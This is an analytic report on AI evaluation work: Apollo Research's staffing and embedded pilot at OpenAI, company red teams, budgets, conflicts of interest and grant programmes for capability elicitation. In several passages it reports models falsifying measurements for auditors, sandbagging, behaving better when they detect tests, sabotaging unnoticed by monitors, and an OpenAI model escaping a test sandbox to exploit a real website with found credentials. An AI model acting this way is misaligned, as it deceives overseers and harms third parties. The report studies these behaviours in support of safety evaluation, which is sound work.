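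To protect its public purpose, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. The board had three seats in January 2026, so mission directors would have one seat of the three, or two if the board expanded to six. They can object, and can decide a vote when the other directors disagree, but they cannot outvote the other directors combined.

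### What its staff do

Apollo Research has moved some of its effort away from evaluation. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluations as the research team's second priority, behind a "science of scheming" that studies how longer and more demanding training changes models' behaviour. Apollo argues that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do. It still runs regular test campaigns, partly to separate patterns that appear in many models from those specific to one.

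A newer team builds monitors for coding agents. Half the team does research and the other half develops Watcher, a product that blocks an agent's dangerous actions as they happen and lets customers analyse past failures. The governance team works on loss of control, companies' internal use of their own models, and the automation of AI research. Apollo had three people in San Francisco in May and wanted more than ten there by the end of the year. It also planned to open a Washington office in June.

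The eight people whom Apollo Research's *About Apollo* features most prominently give an idea of the range of jobs:

| Function | People featured | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 3 | Chief governance officer and two staff |
| Science | 2 | Head of research and one technical staff member |
| Monitoring and product | 1 | Chief executive |
| Infrastructure and security | 1 | Technical staff member |
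| Operations | 1 | Chief operating officer |

Senior staff and governance specialists are more visible than engineers, so these eight are not a representative sample. A reasonable guess for the wide count is 25 to 40 people. A much smaller company could hardly lend six people to one client while also running a product, a policy team and tests for other clients.

If 12 to 15 of Apollo's staff work on scheming research and its infrastructure, and they spend half their time on evaluation, Apollo has the equivalent of six to eight people working full-time on evaluation of all kinds. Most of that work concerns models' tendencies. If between a third and a half of it measures capability, the middle count is two to four, and the narrow count is at most about two.

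### Why tests of scheming still need elicitation

Scheming tests measure tendencies rather than maximum skill. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5 before its release, the model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements, used tools it had promised not to use, and deliberately underperformed to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 behaved this way less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

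Testers need elicitation because they have to know what a model can do before they can say that it is holding back. Suppose a model scores 85 per cent on an arithmetic test, but only 40 per cent after reading that a high score will lead its developer to remove its mathematical ability. The drop suggests sandbagging. If weak prompts had limited the first score to 45 per cent, the testers would probably have seen a five-point difference and dismissed it as noise.

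The prompt also affects how often the model misbehaves. Apollo found that stating a goal strongly in GPT-5's instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was, so a tester who tries only mild instructions may miss the misbehavior.

Evaluations are more likely to miss misbehaviour when models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo has found that models appear better aligned when they reason about being overseen. A model might misbehave in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it never recognises a test, 300 runs have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching the misbehaviour at least once. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the rate per run falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance falls to 26 per cent. Making the tests more realistic would help more than doubling the number of runs, which would raise the chance only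 to 45 per cent.

Some of Apollo's work has been capability evaluation in the strict sense. Until about November 2024, it mostly built tests of the argument that models could not reason well enough to scheme. Several leading models then proved able to scheme in tests that gave them a reason to, and Apollo concluded that the argument no longer held in general. It then turned to the question of whether models could do harm by scheming, for example by training a hidden backdoor into another AI system or steering a safety researcher's work.

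### Six people inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

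Apollo had been asking for this kind of access. External testers have often received only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about a company's monitoring, or about what a model does inside the company before release.

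For the pilot, OpenAI is to provide relevant code and datasets, results from reinforcement learning (training by reward) along with the available reasoning, and the ability to question intermediate versions of models. These details come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The access covers only the claims, models and periods that the two sides have agreed on. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it makes the company look bad.

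Conversations with staff are more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that the evaluators also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

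Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three questions. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect a reader's ability to judge those conclusions. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

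Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo's agreed access includes that weekend's logs, Apollo can check the story and publish the finding. If the access doesn't include those logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, readers will learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how this limited the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. This is better than silence, but it leaves OpenAI with considerable control over the most awkward findings.

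Apollo accurately calls the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and two of his colleagues for what it described as breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Korbak later accused the company of quietly retreating from Altman's promise. He and one of the others believed they had been fired over their communication with evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who remember the episode may be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

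The pilot amounts to 24 person-months, or two full-time equivalents for a year. It would cost $0.7–0.9 million at the $350,000 to $454,000 per person that IFP estimated for the American government's testing centre. That excludes the computing power and staff time OpenAI provides. Press coverage of the pilot does not give the price or name the payer. OpenAI is the most likely payer, because Apollo generally asks for fair market payment.

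Apollo's team will have 24 person-months, or about 500 person-days, which is a lot for outside scrutiny. By comparison, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, a total of 18 person-days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that these earlier investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's.

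The team will spend little of the time on capability elicitation. If it divides its work evenly among the four questions, it will spend six person-months trying to elicit subversion, which is a tendency rather than a capability.

OpenAI signed agreements with three other organisations at the same time, on different terms:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with freedom to set its own priorities and run elicitation experiments within that run. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement.
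- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. The two sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will monitor and debug training runs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, which makes the job closer to consultancy than to an audit.

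As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that a company under independent investigation should not be able to set different terms for each investigator.

### Should the client pay the examiner?

Fees could solve some of the problems Apollo had in 2024. A company that pays for regular tests gives an evaluator predictable income, and managers who spend less time fundraising have more time for research. Clients can also pay for work that no donor has funded. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model.

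Closer access is a weaker argument for paid work. Apollo's work for OpenAI over several years probably helped it get the pilot, and its staff have learned how the company's models behave. But METR is in the same programme, and it took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation. A company needs a reason to give evaluators access, and public pressure seems to work as well as a paid contract.

The objection to fees is that they give an evaluator a reason to please its client. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Venkatasubramanian asks whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, fears that evaluators will start "rubber-stamping" results to keep their clients.

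The small number of leading AI companies makes this worse. An accountant with 200 clients can lose one with little effect on revenue, but an evaluator with five clients that pay equally would lose a fifth of its revenue. Weak elicitation would also be an easy way to please a client without falsifying anything. The evaluator could stop after three prompts instead of thirty and truthfully report that it found no dangerous ability.

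Apollo Research handles conflicts of interest mostly through rules. Its conflict-of-interest policy bars employees with a financial interest in a company from evaluating that company, and says Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its results. The recusal rule covers an employee who owns OpenAI shares, but not Apollo's own interest in keeping OpenAI as a client, which everyone at Apollo shares.

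The right to explain what OpenAI withheld is a stronger protection, because readers can discount a conclusion when they know what the evaluators could not examine. The mission directors may also help if they hear about a dispute in time.

Selling Watcher to banks or software firms would make Apollo less dependent on AI companies' fees. But Apollo is first offering the product to companies at the forefront of developing or using AI agents, and some of those may be companies it evaluates. Apollo could then lose a software contract as well as a testing contract over an unfavorable test report.

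Anthropic has acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It is paying directly for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. It thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. A pooled fund could still collect money from AI companies, but someone other than those companies would choose the evaluator, so the evaluator would not lose its next job over a harsh report.

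### Other companies that sell evaluations

Investors have started to put much more money into evaluation than Apollo received from its first donor. Vals AI, which builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026, almost 11 times Open Philanthropy's two grants to Apollo combined. Vals AI's staff grew from eight to about 30 during the year. At IFP's figure of $454,000 per person per year, the money would support a staff of that size for nearly three years without any sales.

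Vals AI's growth adds little to work on dangerous capabilities, though. A customer choosing a model for legal or financial work wants to know how it performs in ordinary use, and may not care what it could do with a week of fine-tuning and 50 attempts. Most of the company belongs in a generous middle count, and an unknown but probably small share of it works on elicitation.

Irregular's work is closer to elicitation because it tests the hacking skills of models from several leading companies. In one test, an OpenAI model reached the internet through a misconfiguration, exploited a basic weakness in a real website, and operated the site with credentials it had found. OpenAI says that Irregular paused the evaluations, notified those affected, and reported related incidents involving other companies' models. When several developers buy tests from the same specialist, one faulty setup can affect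 all of them. Strong elicitation also makes containment harder, since a model with better tools and more time has more ways to escape.

Goodfire sells interpretability rather than capability tests, so its staff don't belong in either the narrow or the middle count. But AI companies value such expertise highly. According to a report by The Information, relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. An evaluator that might sell itself to a client has a conflict of interest that recusal rules can't remove.

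### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. A legal duty is worth more to evaluators than a company's promise because it creates sales every year, even when AI safety is out of the news.

Other governments are preparing for similar work. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one bill that sets up a framework for independent verification organisations and another that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards such organisations. The FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July, includes them too. Under the model that Fathom proposed in 2025, a government licenses private organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom helped draft the federal bill.

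A law like the Illinois one may create only modest direct demand for audits. If ten companies each needed an annual audit the size of Apollo's OpenAI pilot, the work would employ 20 people full time and cost roughly $7–9 million a year. A single audit might satisfy several laws, along with the voluntary agreement that six companies signed at the White House, so adding up the demand from each would overstate the total.

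Only part of that money would pay for elicitation. An auditor can read records and interview staff to check whether a company followed its own safety policy, without running a model. If auditors spent a quarter of their time repeating or extending capability tests, 20 auditors would add five full-time equivalents to the middle count. Assuming testers spend between a fifth and a half of their time on elicitation, it would account for between one and 2.5 of those five. A law requiring auditors to judge whether a company had under-elicited its models would raise elicitation's share considerably.

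Compulsory audits would only partly remove the conflict of interest. A company could no longer punish a critical auditor by cancelling audits altogether, but it could still hire a more accommodating one the following year. Licensing would give auditors a reason to be careful if regulators were willing to withdraw a careless auditor's licence. But regulators would need some elicitation specialists of their own to judge whether an auditor had been careless about elicitation.

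## Evaluation and red-team teams inside AI companies

AI companies also test their own models. Their staff can examine a model still in training, fine-tune it without asking permission and run it without paying list prices. Few outside testers can do all three. The companies disclose little about how many people do this work, so most of the staff numbers below are estimates, each given with its method. These estimates are middle counts unless otherwise noted.

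### Anthropic

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team looks for ways its models could contribute to a catastrophe. Schechner reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that the team had grown to 11 people under Logan Graham. Anthropic has expanded quickly since then. If the team has grown two- to fourfold, it now has roughly 20 to 40 people.

Some of the work by Anthropic's red team is elicitation in the narrow sense. In one project described on the team's blog, researchers gave language models a new set of hacking tools. Models without fine-tuning for cybersecurity could then carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of computers. In another project, the team let Claude, Anthropic's model, run a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month. The team learned how a model behaves in an ordinary job, but wasn't trying to find the most the model could do.

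A separate group under Sam Bowman runs alignment evaluations, which mostly measure tendencies. Some of Anthropic's alignment research also tests capability, such as SHADE-Arena, which tests whether an AI agent can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing. If 10 to 20 people work on alignment evaluation and spend a quarter of their time on capability, they add three to five full-time equivalents, bringing Anthropic's middle count to about 25 to 45.

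### OpenAI

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to study catastrophic risks, from phishing to nuclear threats. Less than a year later it moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to a job on AI reasoning. In December 2025 the company was looking for a new head of preparedness, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αναζητά νέο Επικεφαλής Ετοιμότητας*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch. The new head would run the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking abilities that could cause severe harm.

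Sam Altman mentioned cybersecurity, biology, systems that can improve themselves, and the effect of models on mental health when he advertised the job. The first three call for capability tests. Mental health work mainly concerns how a model behaves toward its users, so the people doing it would fall outside the middle count.

If each of the three capability areas has five to ten testers, and another five people maintain shared tools, OpenAI has 20 to 35 people working on capability evaluation. This is a guess based on the range of work, not a reported team size. Researchers in OpenAI's Safety Systems group work on robustness and oversight, among other subjects, and some of them probably help with tests, which would raise the total.

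### Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, the Frontier Safety Risk Assessment team runs evaluations, works out how a model could cause harm and maintains the company's safety framework. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists it as one of seven safety teams. Another of the seven, Loss of Control, runs alignment evaluations.

Google DeepMind's spending can be used to estimate the size of the first team. The company spent £1.3 billion in 2024, excluding most of the computing costs for its Gemini models. If each employee cost £340,000, the equivalent of IFP's $454,000 figure for the American government's centre, that would have supported about 3,800 people. The *Shallow Review* puts safety staff at under 3 per cent of the total, or at most 115 people. Dividing them equally among seven teams gives 16 each. Google DeepMind probably pays more than a government does, and doubling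 the cost per person lowers the estimate to eight people per team.

The estimate is therefore 8 to 16 people, costing up to £5.6 million a year, excluding most computing. It could be too low if the £1.3 billion doesn't cover staff Google employs elsewhere, or if the evaluation team is larger than the other six.

### Meta and xAI

Meta describes safety as "integrated into" its research on capabilities, which makes a separate evaluation team hard to identify. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* names 19 people there. The papers it lists are about training models to behave safely and securing AI agents, rather than measuring dangerous abilities. If a quarter to half of those 19 people work on capability tests, Meta has five to ten people doing this work.

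xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has an Applied Safety team and a Model Evaluation team, both "nominally" focused on misuse. The same source names eight staff and an outside adviser, Dan Hendrycks. An even division of the eight between the two teams would put four on evaluation, and eight is a reasonable upper figure if both teams run tests.

Counting names is a poor way to estimate the size of these teams. The *Shallow Review* identifies Graham as the head of the Frontier Red Team but omits him from its list of 23 people at Anthropic. Large companies may also employ many testers who are never listed as authors on a paper.

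### Safety staff as a share of all staff

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also estimates what proportion of each company's staff work on safety. All five figures are upper limits.

| Company | Safety staff as a share of all staff | Estimated capability-evaluation staff | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 5% | 25–45 | Reported team size, scaled up, plus part of alignment evaluation |
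| Google DeepMind | Under 3% | 8–16 | Total spending and safety share |
| OpenAI | Under 3% | 20–35 | Assumed number of testers per risk area |
| Meta | Under 2% | 5–10 | Part of the named staff |
| xAI | Under 1% | 4–8 | Named staff |

The methods differ too much for the staff estimates to rank the companies. Google DeepMind could easily have more evaluators than OpenAI.

The percentages are also rough. The reviewers used only public information, spent about two hours on each entry, and did not claim to be specialists in most of the field. They defined AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, and mostly left out misuse and general capability evaluations. A biologist who tests whether a model could help a terrorist might therefore not count as safety staff.

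Meta had more than 70,000 employees in 2025, most of whom had nothing to do with building AI models. Two per cent of them would be 1,400 people, far more than you would expect from the 19 names. The percentage makes more sense as a share of Meta's AI staff, but then it can't be compared with a share of everyone at Anthropic.

A different definition of safety would change the result even more. The reviewers estimate that more than 500 full-time equivalents work, "in some sense", on improving models' behaviour by adjusting their outputs, mostly in the teams that refine models after their main training. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites figures from the film *The AI Doc* of fewer than 200 people focused specifically on AI safety and more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence, a ratio of under 1 per cent. The film must be using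 a narrower definition, since the reviewers' 500 alone would be more than twice its safety total.

### Why no company publishes an evaluation budget

Accounting rules don't require AI companies to report separately what they spend on evaluation and red-teaming. A listed company reports research and development as a total, and an American private company usually doesn't have to publish accounts.

A company would also struggle to work out the figure. Suppose engineers build a coding test, and the training team runs it every night to check a new model's progress. The red team later uses the same results to judge whether the model could write malware. The computing bill could go under training, product development or safety, and any split would be somewhat arbitrary. Staff who build shared testing software are hard to classify for the same reason.

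Secrecy is another reason not to publish testing budgets. Anthropic treats details of its training and computing power as trade secrets, according to Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A precise testing budget could help a rival estimate how many versions of a model the company had trained, or how much the model cost to run. Critics would also compare a small published budget with the company's revenue, while some investors might question the need for a large one.

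A rough estimate is still possible from headcount, pay and computing costs. METR's pay range for researchers, $250,000 to $450,000, is a reasonable proxy for cash pay at the companies, though employees' shares can be worth far more.

The table applies this to Anthropic's Frontier Red Team alone, without the alignment evaluators.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 | 30 | 40 |
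| Cost per person | $0.5 million | $0.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Total staff cost | $10 million | $24 million | $60 million |
| Large test runs per year | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost per run | $17,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 |
| Total computing cost | $3 million | $10 million | $26 million |
| Annual cost | $13 million | $34 million | $86 million |

The low estimate of the cost per person is $350,000, the middle of METR's salary range, plus 40% for overheads. The high estimate is a $1 million package of salary and shares, plus 50%. The number of runs is a guess, but the prices per run are close to what ARC Prize paid for its two runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Anthropic can run its own models for less than a customer would pay, although computers running tests can't serve paying customers.

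If elicitation makes up between a fifth and a half of the work, the central estimate of spending on it is $7–17 million a year, with a full range of $3–43 million.

Pay is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate. With the other inputs at their central values, moving from the low to the high cost per person adds $30 million. Moving from the low to the high computing cost adds $23 million, and doubling the team from 20 to 40 people adds $16 million. Learning what team members earn in shares would therefore improve the estimate more than learning the team's exact size.

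### Do companies under-elicit their own models?

Critics have accused most of the large companies of testing their models too weakly. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists under-elicitation among the criticisms of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and "extreme underelicitation" for Meta. Its entry for xAI lists other criticisms instead, including broken promises and poor security. An earlier 2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute found no description of elicitation techniques from Meta or xAI.

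A high score on a test of dangerous abilities can oblige a company to add safeguards or delay a release, so a team under pressure has little reason to try another scaffold. Companies have more reason to seek high scores on ordinary benchmarks, because those scores attract customers. OpenAI had good reason to want a better ARC-AGI-3 result when it found the two settings that were holding back its score. A company might not look as hard for settings that were holding back its score on a bioweapons test.

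AI companies have reason to test their own models carefully, because missing a dangerous ability could lead to lawsuits, new laws and a public scandal after release. Their staff also know the models better than any outsider. But neither the incentive nor the knowledge helps much if the release date arrives before the testers have finished.

METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025 and expected "more elicitation effort" to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. METR did not think more time would be enough, because it considered testing before release an inadequate way to manage risk by itself.

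In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could automate AI research, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, and objected to its sample size, lack of detailed questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

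Small samples are a problem even when everyone agrees. If a company asks 16 employees whether a model can do a certain job and all 16 say no, as many as 17 per cent of its staff could still say yes (at that share, the chance of 16 noes is 0.83¹⁶, or about 5 per cent). Those employees could be the ones who had found the best way to use the model.

METR was criticising a survey rather than a badly run test, so this isn't a textbook case of under-elicitation, but the effect is similar. Employees describe what a model does for them with their usual tools and prompts. An employee who has never given the model a day to work on a problem can't say what it would do in that time. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the criticism applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the later Mythos Preview.

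Anthropic continued to open its assessments to METR, which on 5 November published a review of the same section of the company's August report. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design tests that accurately measure a frontier model's abilities and safeguards. It points out that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to test models that can use tools and work for hours. Better guidance helps outside testers, but it doesn't show how much effort a company put into testing a particular model.

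### Elicitation by product teams

Product teams use many of the same techniques. An engineer who builds a coding assistant writes prompts, connects tools, adjusts how much history the model keeps and reads failed runs to see what went wrong. This work brings out ability that the model already has, though product teams don't usually call it elicitation. For instance, features that OpenAI had developed to handle long tasks raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

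One person can do both kinds of work. Graham (2025) describes his job as head of the Frontier Red Team as "evaluating and enhancing advanced capabilities of AI models". Someone who finds a better way to make a model hack a test network has learned something useful for defending real networks, which the company may want to sell.

Including product work would greatly increase the narrow count. If the roughly 500 people who refine models after training spend a tenth of their time on work that a red team would recognise as elicitation, they would add 50 full-time equivalents. By the estimates above, the five companies' evaluation teams have 62 to 114 people, who contribute 12 to 57 full-time equivalents if they spend a fifth to a half of their time on elicitation.

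But product teams want good results at a price customers will pay. If a scaffold raised a model's success rate at finding software flaws from 20 to 30 per cent but used 40 times as much computing, a product manager would probably reject it, while a well-funded attacker might gladly use it. Product teams also have no reason to train a model to answer questions about dangerous viruses, or to remove the refusals that mask its capabilities. Much of what they learn about coding will carry over to hacking, but less of it will help with biology.

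Timing also limits the benefit. Engineers often keep improving a product for months after its release, when the safety team has already finished its tests. A test from March can be out of date by June, even though the model hasn't changed, because customers now have better tools. Product teams can therefore reduce the work of elicitation only if they share their best setups with the testers and the testers retest older models.

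### The pledges to host embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the promise the same day. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

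According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted the evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They would also report incidents and assess whether models and their training are aligned. Most of this is inspection rather than capability testing, but access to models in training could help with elicitation, since evaluators could fine-tune a model or find out what its developers had tried.

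The first large sum came six days later, when Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each said in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic's share comes to $200 million a year, about six times the central estimate for its Frontier Red Team and enough to pay for 440 people at $454,000 each.

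Not all of that should be counted as evaluation spending yet. The total is only what the companies expect to spend, and neither said how much it would spend in the first year. Accenture's half could include training its own consultants. Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for now, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, Accenture partner for independent frontier AI evaluation*, so adding the two billions could count the same dollars twice if Accenture reinvests its fees.

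Accenture also has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide notes. Anthropic itself requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, among other conditions, according to Clubic. Accenture's consulting business is in tension with the second requirement.

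On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic worries that the design could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. METR has agreed to keep the embedded team's work from its researchers on other Anthropic projects.

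Anthropic is developing three levels of access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*:

- Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Those at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may challenge them in public.
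- Those at the third level have similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. METR is at this level.

These terms are better than the ones Anthropic first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. OpenAI has since begun a more limited pilot with four organisations. thezvi argues that the pilot falls well short of Altman's pledge, and quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October. Balesni recalled outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in full.

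Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said they would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. He compared them unfavourably with the teams of resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, an analogy Anthropic had used. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was more enthusiastic and hoped other AI companies would do the same.

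The team probably costs METR $2–4 million a year. The lower figure is based on IFP's $350,000 per person, and the higher one is based on the $600,000 METR would spend per employee if its budget has reached $24 million. Anthropic had discussed arrangements in which non-profits would use their own money, so donors are probably paying for most of the team. They can afford it, given METR's $71 million in new commitments, but METR may not be able to find enough people. It had 25 technical staff in late November, and a team of six at each of the five companies would require 30.

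## Philanthropic grant programmes for evaluation

Besides supporting METR directly, donors pay for evaluation through grant programmes that invite proposals from universities, non-profits and companies. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has run two calls for proposals on measuring what AI systems can do. In the second, it asked for research on elicitation, but most of the grants that can be traced to Coefficient paid for benchmarks or for organisations' general costs.

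### The 2023 call for agent benchmarks

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that would test AI agents on difficult real-world tasks. Some experts expected agents to outperform professionals at almost everything within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few industries. Existing benchmarks could not settle this disagreement because most used self-contained questions, games or simple web searches, and an agent could do well on all of these and still be useless for office work.

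In its call for agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy wanted realistic tasks, including some that would clearly matter if an agent could do them, and scores that would rise gradually as agents improved. The hardest tasks had to take a human expert a few hours or more. It would accept a benchmark with only ten or twenty tasks, or one that cost thousands of dollars to run. It expected to give $0.3 million to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including computing and model access. It closed the call in July 2024 after awarding $25 million.

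Governments soon used some of the resulting benchmarks. Open Philanthropy later reported that the British and American institutes included LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and Cybench, a set of hacking problems, in their pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Open Philanthropy's rules left little room for elicitation research. Applicants had to show how at least one agent performed on their new benchmark, so every project needed some prompting and scaffolding. But the rules excluded proposals mainly about designing better agents and testing them on existing benchmarks, which closely resembles elicitation research. They also excluded studies of whether agents refuse harmful requests when users try to trick them.

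Four grants from the call give an idea of what it paid for:

- The Center for Open Science received $1.7 million over two years for a benchmark of how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct research, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Open Science LLM Research Benchmark*.
- Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan.
- Stanford University received $880,000 over two years for an experiment led by Tatsunori Hashimoto on whether agents can come up with good machine-learning research ideas (Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*).
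- Princeton received another $863,143 for a benchmark of AI research skills led by Arvind Narayanan, as Longterm Wiki's *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark* records.

The four grants total $4.5 million, or 18 per cent of the call's $25 million budget. At their average of $1.1 million, the full budget would have funded about 22 projects. All four grants were for measuring abilities with new tests, and none was mainly for elicitation methods.

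The call must still have paid for some elicitation. If the researchers spent 10 to 20 per cent of their money on running and improving their agents, elicitation received $2.5–5 million in total, or about $1.3–2.5 million a year if every grant lasted two years.

### What the 2025 call asked for

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a second call for proposals, arguing that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Companies and governments had become interested in if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specific step, such as pausing training or improving security, if a model crosses a capability threshold. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can agree on such a rule, because the developer doesn't have to act until the model crosses the threshold. But the rule is useless if the tests can't detect when that happens.

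The funder invited work in three areas:

- New benchmarks would test AI agents for abilities relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research or carrying out a complete cyber-attack. They had to be hard enough for a high score to be convincing evidence of danger. Many existing tests could only reassure people when a model failed them.
- Research on the science of evaluation would study how prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning change a score, whether cheap tests can predict the results of expensive ones, and how results can mislead.
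- Work on outside access would establish what information independent evaluators need and how they could test a model without putting the developer's secrets at risk.

Grants were to range from $0.2 million to $5 million, and the deadline was 1 April 2025. Companies could apply but had to meet a higher standard than non-profits. The first stage was a form that took about an hour to fill in, so an academic could submit a half-formed idea with little effort.

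Elicitation came mostly under the second area. Open Philanthropy wanted evaluators to establish "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". It asked how to quantify improvements "such as elicitation, scaffolding, or tooling effort" and how much testers gain from each additional investment in them.

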